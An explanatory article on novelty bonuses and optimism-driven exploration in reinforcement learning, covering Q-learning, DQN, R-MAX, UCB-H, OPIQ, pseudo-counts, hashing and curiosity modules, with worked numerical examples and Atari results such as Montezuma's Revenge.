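# Novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning and whether novelty-seeking outlasts them

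## Reinforcement learning and the problem of rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting, observing what follows and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find good outcomes by itself. Where good outcomes are rare, it may go through millions of attempts without reaching one. A novelty bonus is extra reward that a designer gives the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it has something to learn from in the meantime.

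### States, values and the Q-learning update

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) lays out the usual formal scheme, in which time is divided into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Many tasks are split into episodes, each of which ends at a terminal state, such as a lost game or a reached exit, after which the agent starts again.

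The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 twenty steps away adds only about 1.2 to the return.

A value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of the return from a state or from an action in that state. The usual symbol for the second is Q(s, a). An agent with accurate estimates needs no further plan, since it can take the action with the highest Q wherever it finds itself. Q-learning is a way of getting such estimates from experience. It rests on the Bellman equation, an identity which holds that the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. After each step the agent moves its old estimate part of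 the way towards that sum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose an agent at a junction in a maze has an estimate of 4 for turning right. It turns right, receives no reward, and arrives in a square where its best estimate is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the error is 9 − 4 = 5, and the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

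The reward in that step was zero, so the estimate rose only because the next square already had a high estimate. In this way, value spreads backwards from a reward, step by step, to the states that lead to it. But if every estimate starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the target and the error are also zero, and the agent learns nothing about which way to go.

### From a table to a network

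The simplest agent keeps its value estimates in a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. That works for a maze of a hundred squares but not for a video game played from the screen. A frame on the Atari 2600 console has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called the tabular approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each value separately, "without any generalisation".

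The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaced the table with a neural network. The network takes in the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs one value for each legal action. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the output and r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the same target used in the table-based update. Using the same architecture and training settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

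Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every state. When training raises the estimate for climbing a ladder in one room, the estimates for ladders in similar-looking rooms tend to rise as well, even in rooms the agent has never entered. This generalisation makes learning from pixels feasible, but the estimate for a new state is an extrapolation, which is good only if states that look alike also lead to similar results. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a DQN network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. Within a game, though, any reward included in the training target can spread to the estimates for unvisited states, whatever its source or purpose.

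### Why random action fails

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest will never find out that a neglected one is better, but if it keeps trying neglected actions, it gives up reward it could have had. The common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. The rule does not take into account what the agent has tried before.

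A corridor of n steps shows the weakness of random exploration. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, one of them correct, and the only reward is at the far end. The episode lasts exactly n steps, so an agent that makes a single wrong move misses the reward. An agent choosing uniformly at random gets each step right with probability 1/2, so it makes all n correct moves with probability 2⁻ⁿ and needs 2ⁿ episodes on average to reach the reward once. That is 1,024 episodes for ten steps, about a million for twenty, and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

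Researchers use a version of this corridor, called Deep Sea, as a standard test. Its designers choose at random, for each cell, which of the two actions leads onward, so an agent cannot succeed by simply repeating one action (*Space-sampled Value Decay*, 2026). *Langevin DQN* (2020) explains why tuning ε does not help either: if the agent starts with uninformative estimates, then until its first success its "greedy" choices are as arbitrary as random ones, and its chance of success stays at 2⁻ⁿ. Deep Sea also gives a tiny penalty for each correct move, which lowers the chance further because the agent meets the penalty long before it reaches the treasure.

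A learner that explores well can solve the corridor quickly. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calculates how fast the best possible learner could do it. That learner takes the onward action in every cell where it already knows which action that is, and guesses only at the first cell where it doesn't. For a corridor of n steps, it needs (n + 1)/2 episodes on average. With twenty steps that is 10.5 episodes, compared with a million for random choice. The best learner differs from random choice by using what the paper calls deep exploration: choosing an action partly because it puts the agent in a position to learn something later.

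*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same exponential growth for a chain similar to the corridor and calls the setting very representative of problems with sparse reward. That seems somewhat too strong, because the exponential growth depends on mistakes being fatal. If a wrong move only sets the agent back one step and the episode never ends, a random walk reaches the end of a twenty-step corridor in about 400 steps, since the time grows roughly with the square of the length. Real tasks lie somewhere between these two cases.

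Unlike the bare corridor, some tasks are hard even though the agent receives rewards early on. *Space-sampled Value Decay* describes another small test, RiverSwim, in which an agent moves along a chain of six states against a current. Staying at the near end gives a reward of 5 each time. The far end gives 10,000, but each attempt to move towards it succeeds only 35 to 40 per cent of the time and earns nothing on the way. The agent can therefore learn to stay at the near end for the easy reward.

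### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of exploration at full scale is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game from 1984. The player steers an explorer through an underground pyramid, climbing ladders and ropes, dodging skulls, and collecting keys that open doors. The first level of the Atari version has 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), the first key is about 70 decisions from the starting point.

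If the first room were a strict two-action corridor, a random agent would need about 10²¹ episodes to get through 70 steps. The actual room is much easier, presumably because many routes lead to the key and the player can undo many missteps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. But later rewards are also hundreds of steps apart, even under optimal play, and a random agent has to be lucky again each time. Discounting also shrinks delayed rewards. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 per cent of its size, and with 0.999 it keeps about 74 per cent. Burda and colleagues found that raising the discount factor for the game's own rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved play.

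For years most published agents scored close to zero. Then Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a novelty bonus to a DQN-type agent. Within 50 million frames, it was consistently getting through 15 rooms. Two years later, Burda and colleagues' agent, which used a different bonus, averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and an average human player scored 4,753.

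*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses on one improved version of DQN. It found that ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the bonus methods consistently reached 2,500 points. Burda and colleagues got 2,497 without a bonus, using another algorithm in a study where most runs took in nearly two billion frames. A lot of experience can therefore replace some directed exploration, so scores above that level are better evidence for bonuses. Bonuses also don't always work. On *Pitfall!*, a game with even rarer rewards, neither of the two agents found any positive reward.

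### Paying for novelty

What these bonus agents have in common is a change to the reward. In place of the task reward alone, the agent learns from a sum, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes in its general form:

combined reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

The task reward, such as points in the game, defines what the designer wants done. The bonus is high in unfamiliar states and falls as they become familiar, with familiarity measured by counting visits or by some other means. The weight β sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. Many papers call the task reward extrinsic and the bonus intrinsic, though "intrinsic reward" also covers any other reward the agent computes internally, including rewards for surprise or for information gained.

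In the Q-learning update, the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus replaces r. Suppose the earlier agent, whose estimates and rewards are all zero, receives a bonus of 1 for entering a new square, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The target is now 0.1, and the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.05. The higher estimate favors repeating the move and, through later updates, moves that lead to it, even though the agent has not yet received any task reward. Starting all the estimates high can have a similar effect.

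The idea is older than deep learning. In 1990 Richard Sutton gave an agent in a changing maze an exploration bonus that grew with the time since it had last tried an action, so that it would go back and check whether a blocked path had opened. Amin and colleagues report that he found this exploration essential in these mazes, even though it could reduce reward in the short run. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that builds a model of its world and receives reward where the model's predictions fail. The reward disappears as the predictions improve, and Schmidhuber called the two phases curiosity and boredom. That paper contained no implementation. In a second paper that year, he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead of error and tested the method with Q-learning in toy worlds of a little over a hundred states, where it cut learning time by an order of magnitude compared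 with random search.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue against combining novelty bonuses with the game's rewards, which they describe as still the dominant approach to hard exploration. Their system uses a novelty measure to steer a search through saved game states, then trains a policy on the successful routes using only the game's own rewards. It averages 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. So novelty can guide exploration without the final agent being rewarded for it, at least where the designer can reset the game at will.

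Most agents receive the novelty bonus, but calling it "intrinsic" can mislead. The term comes from psychology, where an intrinsically motivated person does something for the satisfaction of doing it. In reinforcement learning, it indicates only where the reward comes from. The designer rewards novelty in the hope that an agent drawn to new places will find task reward in some of them.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is unusually well suited to novelty bonuses because the actions that lead to new rooms, such as picking up keys and opening doors, also earn points. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no access to the score. These agents regularly found more than half the rooms, and in one setting four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. This overlap helps the designer, but it makes it hard to tell whether an agent has learned to pursue points or novelty.

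Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a novelty bonus changes the task the agent is solving, and that a bonus which persists may pull the learned policy away from the best solution to the original task. Designers therefore reduce the bonus's weight, β, during training, or choose a bonus that fades as the world becomes familiar. By then the bonus has already shaped the agent's value estimates and habits of action. Since designers reward novelty only as a means to task reward, this raises the question of what the agent keeps once the bonus is gone.

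## Optimism about untried actions

A novelty bonus makes some of an agent's value estimates too high. An action that has never earned anything can then have a higher estimate than one that reliably earns a little, so an agent that acts on its highest estimate will take it. This is an example of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle of setting an action's value estimate above what the evidence supports when there is little evidence, then lowering it as evidence comes in. Adding a bonus to the reward is one way to do this, but it does not directly raise the estimates of actions the agent has never tried.

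### Why it helps to err upwards

An agent that rates a bad action too high tends to take it, get a poor result and lower the estimate. But if it rates a good action too low, it doesn't take the action and gets no evidence to correct the mistake, so the underestimate can last for ever.

Optimism about untried actions was long only a rule of thumb, and a well-known survey of the 1990s listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave it a proof in *R-max*. Their agent follows the best plan according to a deliberately false model of its world. In this model, every action not yet tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward, Rmax, forever. For all other actions, the model uses what the agent has observed.

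The model predicts at least as much reward as the real world gives everywhere, so the predicted reward of its best plan is at least as high as the best real plan could earn. Model and world differ only on paths that reach an under-tried action. If the agent's plan hardly ever reaches one, the prediction is accurate and the agent earns close to the best possible reward. If the agent earns clearly less than that, the plan must be reaching under-tried actions fairly often, and each visit adds to what the agent knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that if average reward falls short of the best by α, the chance of trying an under-tried action during the plan is at least α/Rmax. With a top reward of 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, that is at least one run in ten. The agent can't tell beforehand whether a run will earn near-the-best reward or teach it about an under-tried action, but there are only finitely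 many actions to learn about, so the low-reward runs eventually stop.

This result requires more than optimism. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a general version for any agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The agent's estimates must never fall much below the true optimal values, they must be accurate for the actions it counts as known, and there must be a limit on how many times it can revise an estimate or encounter an unknown action. Without that limit, an agent could go on indefinitely expecting high rewards and not finding them.

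The argument also assumes that the agent can recover from its experiments. Brafman and Tennenholtz concede that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to avoid a wrong action that leads to a state of very low value. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the extreme case, in which the agent's first action takes it into either a high-reward or a low-reward region that it can never leave. They measure success by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent trapped in the low-reward region can still meet their standard perfectly.

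### Three ways to make an agent optimistic

The most direct way is to start every value estimate at the highest value it could have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. R-MAX holds each estimate at this ceiling until the agent has tried the action m times. In the form that Strehl, Li and Littman analyse, with no prior information about the task, its estimates satisfy:

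Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), if n(s, a) ≥ m

Q(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ), if n(s, a) < m

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, R̂ is the average reward it received, and T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′. The sum runs over the next states. For S states and A actions, with high probability the agent acts more than ε worse than optimally on at most about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unlike the 2ⁿ episodes that random choice needs in a corridor. It is still very large, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for practical problems.

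Another way is to put a bonus inside the reward. MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, is the algorithm that inspired Bellemare and colleagues' agent for *Montezuma's Revenge*. It solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

The bonus uses a square root because the likely error of an average over n independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If β is large enough, the estimate plus the bonus stays above the true value with high probability. Strehl and Littman prove the same bound as for R-MAX, up to logarithmic factors, and argue that methods of this kind should learn faster in practice. R-MAX keeps returning to a bad action until it has m samples of it, but a shrinking bonus lets the agent drop the action as soon as another one looks better even after allowing for error.

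The bonus formula divides by zero at n = 0, so the bonus is undefined for an action the agent has never tried. For those actions, MBIE-EB starts the value estimate at 1/(1 − γ), as R-MAX does. The guarantee therefore depends on high starting values for untried actions as well as on a bonus for actions tried a few times.

UCB-H does the same for Q-learning, which keeps no model of the world. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analyse it for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds H. Every estimate starts at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. On the t-th visit to a state and action at a given step of the episode, the update is

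Q(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) Q(s, a) + αₜ [ r + V(s′) + c√(H³ι/t) ], with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t)

V(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, capped at H; c is a constant; and ι is a logarithmic term. The learning rate equals 1 on the first visit, so the first result replaces the starting value, and from then on the bonus has to keep the estimate optimistic. Later the rate falls more slowly than the 1/t of an ordinary average. With H = 10, the tenth update has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.1. The slower decline matters because the early targets contain next-state values that are still close to H, and an ordinary average would keep those inflated values in the estimate for a long time.

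UCB-H has a guaranteed limit on its regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. With high probability, regret after T steps is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), again ignoring logarithms. If the agent runs four times as long, the bound on its total loss only doubles, so the bound on its average loss per step halves. Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do better than the order of √(H²SAT). A later method, UCB-Advantage, reaches that limit up to logarithms, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no known model-free method reaches it at all sample sizes, which suggests that UCB-Advantage does so only once T is large.

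The remaining way is to leave the reward alone and add the bonus to the value estimate at the moment the agent uses it. An agent uses its estimates twice: to choose an action and, in the Q-learning target, to stand in for the rewards still to come. Researchers call the second use bootstrapping. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, add a count-based term in both places:

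Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

N(s, a) is again the number of visits, and the constants C and M set how large the term is and how fast it shrinks. Because of the +1, the formula works at N = 0, where it adds the full C. The complete method, OPIQ, also keeps a β/√N-style bonus in the reward. Rashid and colleagues prove that in the tabular case, with C = H and M at least 1, OPIQ has the same order of regret as UCB-H even though its estimates start at zero. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes a related design in which the agent learns separate value functions for reward and for bonus and combines them when it acts. Changing the weight of the bonus then takes effect immediately, before the agent relearns its values.

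### One state and two actions

Rashid and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show why an untried action needs its own optimism. Left gives a reward of 0.1, right gives 1, and the episode ends after either. Both value estimates start at zero, as they usually do with neural networks, and zero is the lowest possible value when no reward is negative.

The agent is greedy, so it breaks the first tie at random. Suppose it goes left, with a learning rate of 1 and a reward bonus of β/√N with β = 0.5. The estimate for left becomes 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the estimate for right stays at 0. The agent goes left again, and the estimate for left drops to 0.1 + 0.5/√2, or about 0.45. This estimate keeps falling as N grows but never goes below 0.1, so it always exceeds the estimate for right. The agent therefore goes left forever and forgoes a reward of 0.9 in every episode. If it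 had gone right first, it would have gone right forever. The novelty bonus reinforces the first choice because the agent collects it only for the action it has already taken.

Without the reward bonus, the agent instead adds C/(N + 1)ᴹ to its estimates, with C = 1 and M = 2. Both actions start at 0 + 1 = 1. If the agent goes left first, left falls to 0.1 + 1/4 = 0.35 while right stays at 1. The agent then goes right, which rises to 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. After that, right never falls below 1 and left stays at 0.35, so the agent has tried both actions and settled on the better one. If it goes right first, right rises to 1.25 while left stays at 1, and the agent never tries left. This does no harm here because no action can give a reward above 1, but if left gave a reward of 5, the agent would miss it. The term has to be at least as large as the best return the agent could be missing, which is why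 the theory sets C to H, or to 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted case.

Restoring the reward bonus only delays the switch. With β = 1, the value of left is 1.35 after one try and about 0.92 after two, and the agent then goes right.

Real agents, however, are seldom purely greedy. If this one acted at random 1 per cent of the time, it would try the other action after about 200 episodes on average. That much exploration is enough in a single state but not in a long corridor.

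The count term has its own weakness when rewards are random. Suppose left pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while right always pays 0.05. Left is twice as good on average. With C = 1, M = 2 and no bonus in the reward, if the agent's first four tries of left pay nothing, its optimistic estimate for left falls to 1/25 = 0.04. This is below 0.05, so the agent never goes left again. The probability of four such misses is 0.9⁴, about 66 per cent. Rashid and colleagues prove a general version of this failure, which is why they keep the β/√N bonus. That bonus shrinks more slowly and gives the agent time to average out bad luck.

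### What a network does to untried actions

In a table, the estimate for an untried action stays where the designer set it until the agent tries the action, but in a network, any update can change it through generalisation. Rashid and colleagues show this with a simple regression. They set the final-layer bias of ten small networks to 3, so that the outputs started high, and trained each network on the same few data points. The networks learned the right values near the data. Elsewhere, their outputs did not reliably stay high and varied dramatically between networks, although only the random starting weights differed. When the researchers divided the input range into 50 bins, counted the data points in each, and added the count term to a trained network's output, the total was high again wherever there were no data.

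A bonus in the reward doesn't solve this problem. It enters the training target only after the agent has taken an action, so it directly raises values only where the agent has been and, through bootstrapping, along the path that led there. It can affect untried actions only through generalisation, and we can't know in advance whether the network's estimate for such an action will be higher or lower than for its well-explored neighbours. This is the main point Rashid and colleagues make about DQN with a pseudo-count bonus. A pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen states like the present one. They regard this method as a naive extension of UCB-H because it keeps the bonus but loses the high starting values on which the proof depends.

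The bonus is also no longer the confidence margin it was in the theory. For a world of 100 states and four actions, with γ = 0.99, m = 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Strehl and Littman's formula gives a β of about 288. Rashid and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 100 for a DQN in a maze with a goal reward of 10, and 0.1 worked best. A bonus that small can steer exploration, but it can't guarantee that an estimated value is higher than the true one.

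Agents trained with novelty bonuses still explore, as the results on *Montezuma's Revenge* show. Plausibly, the bonus draws the agent back to the edge of what it knows, and a random action or a lucky generalisation then takes it further. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism as Rashid and colleagues, that reward bonuses act only retroactively, and call what is missing "first-visit optimism".

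Wahab and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no counts. The agent has several fixed random networks, each of which assigns an arbitrary value f(s, a) to every state and action. For each network, the designer defines an artificial reward, f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′), so that f is the correct value function for that reward. A second network learns to predict those values from the agent's experience by the usual update. Because the correct values are known, the prediction error is easy to compute, and the agent adds the largest error across the set as a bonus to its estimates when it chooses an action. An untried action is likely to have a large error, which training can reduce to zero. They report that this method beat two reward-bonus methods, including Burda and colleagues' random network distillation, on several classic exploration problems.

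### Tests in a chain, a maze and a game

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ in a chain of 100 states where the agent starts near the left end and has 109 steps per episode. Going left at the left end gives a reward of 0.001, and going right at the right end gives a reward of 1. As in Deep Sea, the effects of the two actions are shuffled from state to state. Over 20 runs of 100,000 steps each, a DQN with only a pseudo-count bonus could not reliably find the large reward, while OPIQ did clearly better than all the baselines. Starting the network's outputs at 1 also helped a good deal, so high starting values can be useful in a network. Subtracting a constant from every reward, which makes a starting value of zero optimistic by comparison, failed in every configuration because the agents quickly converged on the 0.001 reward.

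The maze was a harder test, in which the agent saw an image of 24 by 24 pixels and had 250 steps to reach a goal worth 10. The effects of the actions were again shuffled in every state. Over eight runs of a million steps, OPIQ found the goal and none of the baselines did. Starting the outputs high made very little difference this time. A reduced version of OPIQ that used the count term only for choosing actions also found the goal. This is the most informative result, because that use of the count term was the only difference between the reduced version and the pseudo-count agent, which failed. Using the term in bootstrapping as well made the results steadier.

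OPIQ without the reward bonus did significantly worse in this maze than the other reduced versions, although in theory the bonus should be unnecessary there because nothing in the maze is random. Rashid and colleagues guess that the bonus makes learning easier by giving the network something to learn from at every step. If that is right, part of the benefit of a novelty bonus for a deep agent has little to do with optimism.

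The comparison somewhat favours OPIQ. The researchers reported each method at its best setting, and in the maze they tried 16 settings for OPIQ but only five for the plain pseudo-count agent. Extra tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the plain agent failed to find the goal even at its best setting. The maze's shuffled actions favour OPIQ more than the tuning does. When "right" means something different in every square, what the network learns in one square is a poor guide to the next, and an agent that relies on generalisation for its optimism is at its weakest. Most games are easier for such an agent because their actions have more consistent effects.

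In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the controls work the same way in every room, OPIQ still explored significantly more rooms than the other methods in the study, reliably reaching 12 in 50 million frames. It also scored higher than the plain pseudo-count agent. These results come from four runs. Bellemare and colleagues' agent had already explored more rooms in the same number of frames using only a reward bonus, so the results show an advantage over the baselines in this set-up, but not over every agent that uses only a bonus.

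### Designed optimism and accidental overestimation

Networks also overestimate values without anyone intending it. One cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the target is 0.5 too high on average. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states. Another cause is extrapolation, in which a network assigns high values to states merely because they look similar to states where the agent earned high rewards.

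Designed optimism depends on the visit count. It is greatest for the actions the agent has tried least, and it shrinks on a known schedule with each visit. Because accidental overestimation isn't tied to the count, it can favour an action the agent has taken a thousand times, and new errors can replace the ones that experience has corrected. The difference sometimes doesn't matter, because a greedy agent will try an action with a high estimate, whatever produced that estimate.

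*Beyond Optimism* (2024) tests a Q-learning method that directs exploration through a separate set of learned functions, in tasks where the agent can't always observe its reward. The method did better when its value estimates started low, at −10, because this curbed overestimation. The same initial values made the competing methods, including ones that rely on a bonus, perform significantly worse, mostly because they lost the optimism they needed and settled too early for small coins near their starting position.

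The two are hardest to tell apart when they produce the same number. One of the ten networks from the regression outputs about 3 everywhere before training, because the designer set it up that way. After training, it may still output about 3 at some input far from the data. That value now depends on how the network's random weights happened to fit data from elsewhere, and another network with the same starting bias and the same data may give a low output there. The value still looks like designed optimism that survived training, because the input is as unfamiliar as before and the output is as high.

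Further training would show the difference between a count term and an extrapolated value. If the designer trains the network on more data from other regions, the count term for the unvisited input does not change, while an extrapolated value may rise or fall. If the agent then visits the input, the count term, with C = 1 and M = 2, falls from 1 to 0.25 after the first visit and to 0.11 after the second. How the extrapolated value changes depends on the new data and the rest of the network.

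A novelty bonus in the reward falls between the two. The designer intends a newly found room to have a high value, and that value shrinks as the agent keeps returning. When the network spreads the same value to the unopened room next door, that room's value also comes from the bonus, but it doesn't depend on how often the agent has been there. An observer who only sees the agent walk through the door can't tell which kind of estimate led it there, but the difference shows when the designer withdraws the optimism. Setting C to zero immediately removes the count term from the agent's choices, whereas a high value learned in the network's weights remains until further training changes it.

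## How novelty is measured

A bonus such as β/√n depends on n, the number of times the agent has been in a state before. In a small maze the agent can keep a tally for each square, but video game frames seldom repeat exactly, because an object has moved a few pixels or a counter has changed. Nearly every frame then has a count of zero and earns the full bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one frame over another. The agent needs a measure that treats a frame as familiar if it has seen many similar ones. Methods differ mainly in how they define similarity.

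### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues started from a density model, which assigns a probability to any frame based on the frames it has been trained on so far. Training the model on a frame raises the probability it assigns to that frame, many times over if the frame is new but hardly at all if the model has already been trained on it a thousand times.

To turn this change into a number, suppose the model were a simple tally that had seen the frame N̂ times in n̂ observations. Its probability for the frame before the new observation would be ρ = N̂/n̂, and afterwards ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). The real model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives N̂ = n̂ρ. Putting that into the second gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = n̂ρ + 1, so n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

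N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, illustrate the pseudo-count, N̂, with an environment that shows one of four labels at each step. The predictor starts with an imaginary count of one for each label, so after t observations it gives a label that has appeared N times the probability (N + 1)/(t + 4). Every label starts with probability 1/4. When one appears, its probability rises to 2/5, and the pseudo-count is (1/4 × 3/5)/(2/5 − 1/4) = 0.15/0.15 = 1. If the same label appears at the next step, its probability rises to 1/2, and the pseudo-count is (2/5 × 1/2)/(1/2 − 2/5) = 0.2/0.1 = 2. A bonus of 1/√N̂ therefore falls from 1 to about 0.71. The pseudo-count is always one more than the number of earlier appearances because of the imaginary count.

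The four labels have nothing in common, so seeing one of them leaves the pseudo-counts of the others at 1. Game frames do share parts, so with a model that works pixel by pixel, seeing one frame also raises the pseudo-counts of similar frames. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, then waited and walked again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slowly while the chicken waited at the bottom, since the two scenes look partly alike. However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which were 1,285 for reaching the top and about 140,000 for being at the start. This probably does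 little harm, because the designer tunes β by trial anyway and the rarer event still had the lower pseudo-count.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (Bellemare et al., 2016) sets the bonus for *Montezuma's Revenge* to 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is a frame's pseudo-count. A frame with a pseudo-count of zero earns 0.5, one with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with 100 earns 0.005. The paper also proves that the information the model gains from a frame is at most 1/N̂. Counting visits and rewarding an agent for what it learns are therefore closely related, although researchers had developed the two ideas separately.

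Density models are awkward to use because the formula requires several things of them, which Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) list in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The model must output proper probabilities, which rules out many powerful networks. Its probability for a frame must rise whenever it sees the frame again, and it must update exactly once per visit, so the designer can't train it on batches in the usual way. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple pixel model with a neural network for images, adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. A tally's probabilities shift by about 1/n at the nth observation. If the model's probabilities keep shifting by more than that, frames it has already seen look newer than they are.

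### Hash codes and coin flips

Hashing needs no density model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes how a fixed function turns each frame into a short code and the agent counts the codes in a table. Designers choose a function that tends to give similar frames the same code. If the function shrinks the screen to a few grey blocks, a room with a key and the same room without it may get the same code, so picking up the key does not count as new. If it keeps too much detail, nearly every frame gets its own code and the counts stay near zero. Rashid and colleagues used hashing for their optimistic agent, and Lobel and colleagues class hashing among the workarounds that rely heavily on knowledge of the task.

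Lobel and colleagues' method estimates visit counts from random numbers. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips d coins, writes +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and stores the results as a label for that state. A network then learns to predict the labels. Because they are random, its best prediction for a state with n visits is the average of the n labels. After one visit, this average is +1 or −1 for each coin, so its square is 1. After two visits, it is equally likely to be 0 or ±1, so its expected square is 1/2. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n. The average of the squared outputs over the d coins therefore estimates 1/n, and its square root estimates the familiar bonus 1/√n. Using more coins makes the estimate less noisy.

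Given a state unlike anything in its training data, the network tends to output values near zero, as it does for a state with thousands of visits, so the newest states would earn almost no bonus. Lobel and colleagues therefore add a random prior, a second network whose random weights never change, and scale its outputs so that their average square is 1. On a new state the trained network contributes about 0 and the prior about 1, so the pseudo-count starts at 1 and the bonus at its full size. As visits accumulate, the trained network learns to cancel the prior, leaving only the average of the coin flips. Rashid and colleagues' count term similarly keeps value estimates high for new states.

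In small visual test environments, the coin-flip network recovered the true visit counts where other pseudo-count methods failed. It performed about as well as the best exploration methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* and clearly outperformed random network distillation on several control tasks with rare rewards.

### Prediction error and learned features

An agent can also receive a bonus without counts, wherever its model of the world predicts badly, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning with the intrinsic curiosity module. The module's forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. The forward model gets more training in places the agent visits often, so the error and the bonus are small there.

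The module predicts features, a short list of numbers that a network computes from each frame. Predicting every pixel would be a poor test of familiarity, because much of what moves on a screen has nothing to do with the agent. The other part of the module, the inverse model, trains the network by using the features of two consecutive frames to infer which action led from one to the other. Features that reflect the agent's own movements help with this, but the pattern of passing traffic doesn't, so training doesn't push the network to encode it.

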